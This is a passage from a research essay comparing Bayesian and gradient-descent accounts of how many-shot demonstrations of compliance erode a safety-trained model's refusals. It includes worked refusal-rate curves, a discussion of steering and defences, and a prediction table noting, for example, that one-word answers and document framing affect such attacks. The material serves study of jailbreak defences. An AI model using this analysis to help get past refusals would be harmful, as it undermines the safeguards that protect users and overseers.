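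Trained transformers also fit both descriptions. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) proved that a transformer can carry out either gradient steps or exact ridge updates. Transformers trained on regression problems in that paper matched different textbook methods depending on their depth and the noise in the data, and large models behaved like Bayesian predictors. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) trained a transformer on a mixture of linear and non-linear problems and found it almost indistinguishable from a Bayesian predictor after three or four examples.

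In this setting, matching predictions can't show which account is right. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that they also don't show that ordinary prompts lead to Bayesian inference. The equivalence also depends on squared error. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proves a broader version, in which adapting parameters to a context and routing information by context are both forms of ridge regression. But the proof assumes squared loss, a linear output and fixed features, whereas a language model chooses between tokens and is trained on the logarithm of their probabilities.

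### Where they part

An invented example shows how the two accounts can make different predictions when the outcome is a choice. A model complies with probability p, and its only adjustable parameter is the log-odds of complying, θ. It starts at p = 0.001, so θ₀ = −6.91, and then sees N examples of compliance.

In the Bayesian version, each example has a Bayes factor of e, about 2.72. Each one adds exactly 1 to the log-odds:

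θ = θ₀ + N

The log-odds cross zero at the seventh example.

In the gradient version, each example is one training step of size 1 on the loss −log p. The slope of this loss with respect to θ is −(1 − p), so a step adds 1 − p to the log-odds. That is almost 1 while compliance is rare and almost nothing once it is common. Treating the steps as continuous gives

dθ/dN = 1 − p = 1/(1 + e^θ)

and the solution is

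θ + e^θ = N + θ₀ + e^θ₀

Setting θ to zero gives a crossover at 7.9 examples. This table shows the remaining probability of refusal:

| Examples | Bayesian updating | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 87% | 88% |
| 7 | 48% | 62% |
| 10 | 4.3% | 31% |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 8.5% |
| 100 | effectively zero | 1.1% |

The Bayesian and gradient learners are nearly indistinguishable up to five examples. By 20, the Bayesian learner refuses about two requests in a million and the gradient learner about one in twelve. (Taking the gradient learner's 20 steps one at a time instead of continuously gives 7.7 per cent.) The Bayesian error falls exponentially, whereas the gradient error falls only roughly as 1/N because e^θ eventually dominates the left side of the equation. A different Bayes factor or step size would move the curves but not change how either error falls at large N.

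The difference arises because a gradient learner updates only on its remaining error, so later examples change it less as that error shrinks. A Bayesian who treats the examples as independent evidence gives the twentieth as much weight as the first.

The two accounts also differ on how long a head start lasts. Suppose steering raises the initial log-odds by 2. The Bayesian learner keeps that lead after any number of examples, whereas the gradient learner's lead shrinks to about 0.16 after 20. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, a law with a constant lead fitted the data well, which favours the Bayesian account. But with long prompts the model gave the demonstrated answer almost every time at any steering strength, so those measurements could hardly detect a shrinking lead. A vector added after the layers that do the learning would also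 contribute a constant amount under either account.

The tail is easier to measure. At a refusal rate of 8.5 per cent, 50 independent replies would include at least one refusal about 99 per cent of the time. But the test needs a behaviour whose rate can approach 100 per cent. If even the compliant source refuses some requests, the error levels off and hides the tail. The yes-or-no personality questions therefore suit the test better than harmful requests do.

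### How each account can imitate the other

A slow tail would be evidence against only the simplest Bayesian version, because other Bayesian models can produce one in at least two ways.

One way is to discount the evidence, as the steering law does by making the log-odds grow as N^(1−α). In the invented example, an α of 0.7 and a strength γ of 3.7 put the crossover at eight examples and give a refusal rate of 10 per cent at 20 examples, close to the gradient learner's 8.5. The two differ more clearly at either end of the curve. After one example, the discounted version complies 3.9 per cent of the time and the gradient learner 0.3 per cent. At 100 examples, the discounted version refuses 0.04 per cent of the time and the gradient learner 1.1 per cent. An experiment that measured only the middle of the curve would miss both differences.

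The other way is to consider many hypotheses instead of two. Suppose an assistant's compliance rate could have any value, and the learner begins by treating all values as equally likely. After N examples of compliance, the Bayesian probability of refusal is 1/(N + 2), which is 4.5 per cent at 20 examples and 1.0 per cent at 100. No discount is necessary. Twenty compliant replies are strong evidence against an assistant that usually refuses, but weak evidence against one that refuses one request in twenty. This learner starts at even odds, unlike an aligned model. A prior with most of its weight on a refusing assistant, and the rest spread over all rates, would start with a low probability of compliance, and its probability of refusal would eventually decline just as slowly.

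The gradient-descent account is flexible too. If the step size for the nth example is proportional to 1/√n, the error eventually falls as 1/√N instead of 1/N. Other step-size schedules give different exponents. If the loss falls in proportion to θ, every gradient step adds the same amount to θ, which reproduces the plain Bayesian curve exactly.

The class of Bayesian predictors is broad. Falck and colleagues cite de Finetti's theorem, which states that, under mild conditions, a predictor that gives a sequence of observations the same probability in any order is equivalent to Bayesian updating under some prior. Calling such a predictor Bayesian therefore adds little unless someone also specifies the prior. Similarly, "gradient descent" predicts little without a loss and a step size.

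### Recalling known tasks and learning new ones

The prior determines whether demonstrations only pick out something the model already knows. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied when a transformer learns each of two priors. They drew a fixed number of tasks from a broad distribution, trained transformers on only those tasks, and compared the results with two Bayesian predictors. The memorizing predictor's prior covers only the training tasks, while the generalizing predictor's covers every task the broad distribution could have produced.

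In linear regression, the generalizing predictor is ridge regression. Suppose training contained only two tasks, with weights of 0 and 3, and the prompt contains (1, 2) and (2, 4), which fit the rule y = 2x. At input 3, this rule gives 6. The memorizing predictor gives no probability to a weight of 2 because no training task had it. With noise of variance 1, it puts almost all its probability on a weight of 3 and predicts 9. Ridge regression predicts 5.

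Wurgaft and colleagues found the same pattern in regression, classification and a task about drawing coloured balls from urns. Transformers trained on few tasks behaved like the memorizing predictor, while those trained on many behaved like the generalizing one. At intermediate numbers of tasks, they generalized first and then shifted towards memorizing as training continued.

Their explanation is a trade-off between fit and simplicity. Recall predicts the training tasks better, but storing many tasks is more complex than learning one general rule. After T training steps, the log-odds of recall over generalization are

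γT^(1−α) × (how much better recall fits) − (how much more complex recall is)

Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the model generalizes. If there are few enough tasks, the first term later overtakes it. With more tasks, the switch takes disproportionately longer and may never come. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only three constants to checkpoints from 11 training runs, and in regression the formula accounted for about 97 per cent of the variation in the transformers' predictions. (The discount on demonstrations in the steering law follows this formula, even though T counts training steps and not examples in a prompt.)

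The settings were simple, two predictors were enough to describe them, and none involved safety training. Still, the results suggest two ways a suppressed behaviour could return. Demonstrations could lead the model to infer a harmful character it knows from pretraining, as in the usual Bayesian account. If the model has also learned a general rule for continuing consistent patterns, the demonstrations could recreate the behaviour without any such character. Small transformers kept the general rule when their training tasks were highly varied, and pretraining text contains an enormous variety of tasks.

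The same reasoning applies to defences. A model trained on a narrow set of many-shot prompts might memorize when to refuse and fail on unfamiliar prompts, while more varied training should favour a general rule for resisting many-shot prompts. This fits Ackerman and Panickssery's finding that their defence worked on new data only when the training prompts used many different speaker labels. This is only suggestive evidence, because fine-tuning a chat model differs in many ways from training a small transformer from scratch.

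### What each account predicts

An effect of example order would rule out some versions of each account, but neither account as a whole. In the invented example, a gradient learner starts at even odds and sees one example of compliance and one of refusal. Its probability of compliance ends at 47 per cent if the refusal comes last and 53 per cent if the compliance comes last. With steps four times as large, the figures are 18 and 82 per cent. A Bayesian learner that treats the examples as independent evidence ends at 50 per cent in either order, and so does a gradient learner that averages over both examples before taking a step. But a Bayesian learner that allows for an assistant changing its behaviour would, like the first gradient learner, give more weight to the latest example.

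More safety training delays the crossover by about the same amount in both learners. Lowering the initial probability from one in a thousand to one in a million moves the crossover from the seventh to the fourteenth example for the Bayesian learner and from the eighth to the fifteenth for the gradient learner. If the early-token account is right, training a model to recover partway through a harmful reply should delay the crossover more than making its opening refusal even more likely.

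The effect of framing distinguishes the accounts better, because only the Bayesian account directly explains why Gemini's answers changed when the same advice appeared as documents. In principle, the accounts also predict different activations, but most existing measurements, such as the drift that Chen and colleagues saw in Llama and Qwen, fit more than one account.

The table gives the plain version of each account.

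| Feature | Bayesian | Gradient descent | Early tokens | Distinctive or shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail of the curve | Error falls exponentially | Error falls roughly as 1/N | No prediction | Distinctive, but shared if the Bayesian version discounts evidence or has many hypotheses |
| Order of demonstrations | No effect if they are independent | No effect in one batch; the latest count most if taken one at a time | No prediction | Shared |
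| More safety training | Later crossover; the gap in log-odds lasts | Later crossover; the gap in log-odds closes | Longest delay if training reaches later tokens | Later crossover is shared; the other predictions are distinctive |
| One-word answers | Demonstrations work | Demonstrations work | No special weakness, because there are no later tokens | Shared by Bayesian and gradient descent; distinctive for early tokens |
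| Same text in a new frame | Effect depends on what the frame implies about the assistant | Same effect if the request-and-reply pairs remain | Effect only through the opening words | Distinctive |
| Activations | Hold the relative weights of possible sources | Shift as they would after fine-tuning on the demonstrations | Change most where the reply begins | Distinctive |
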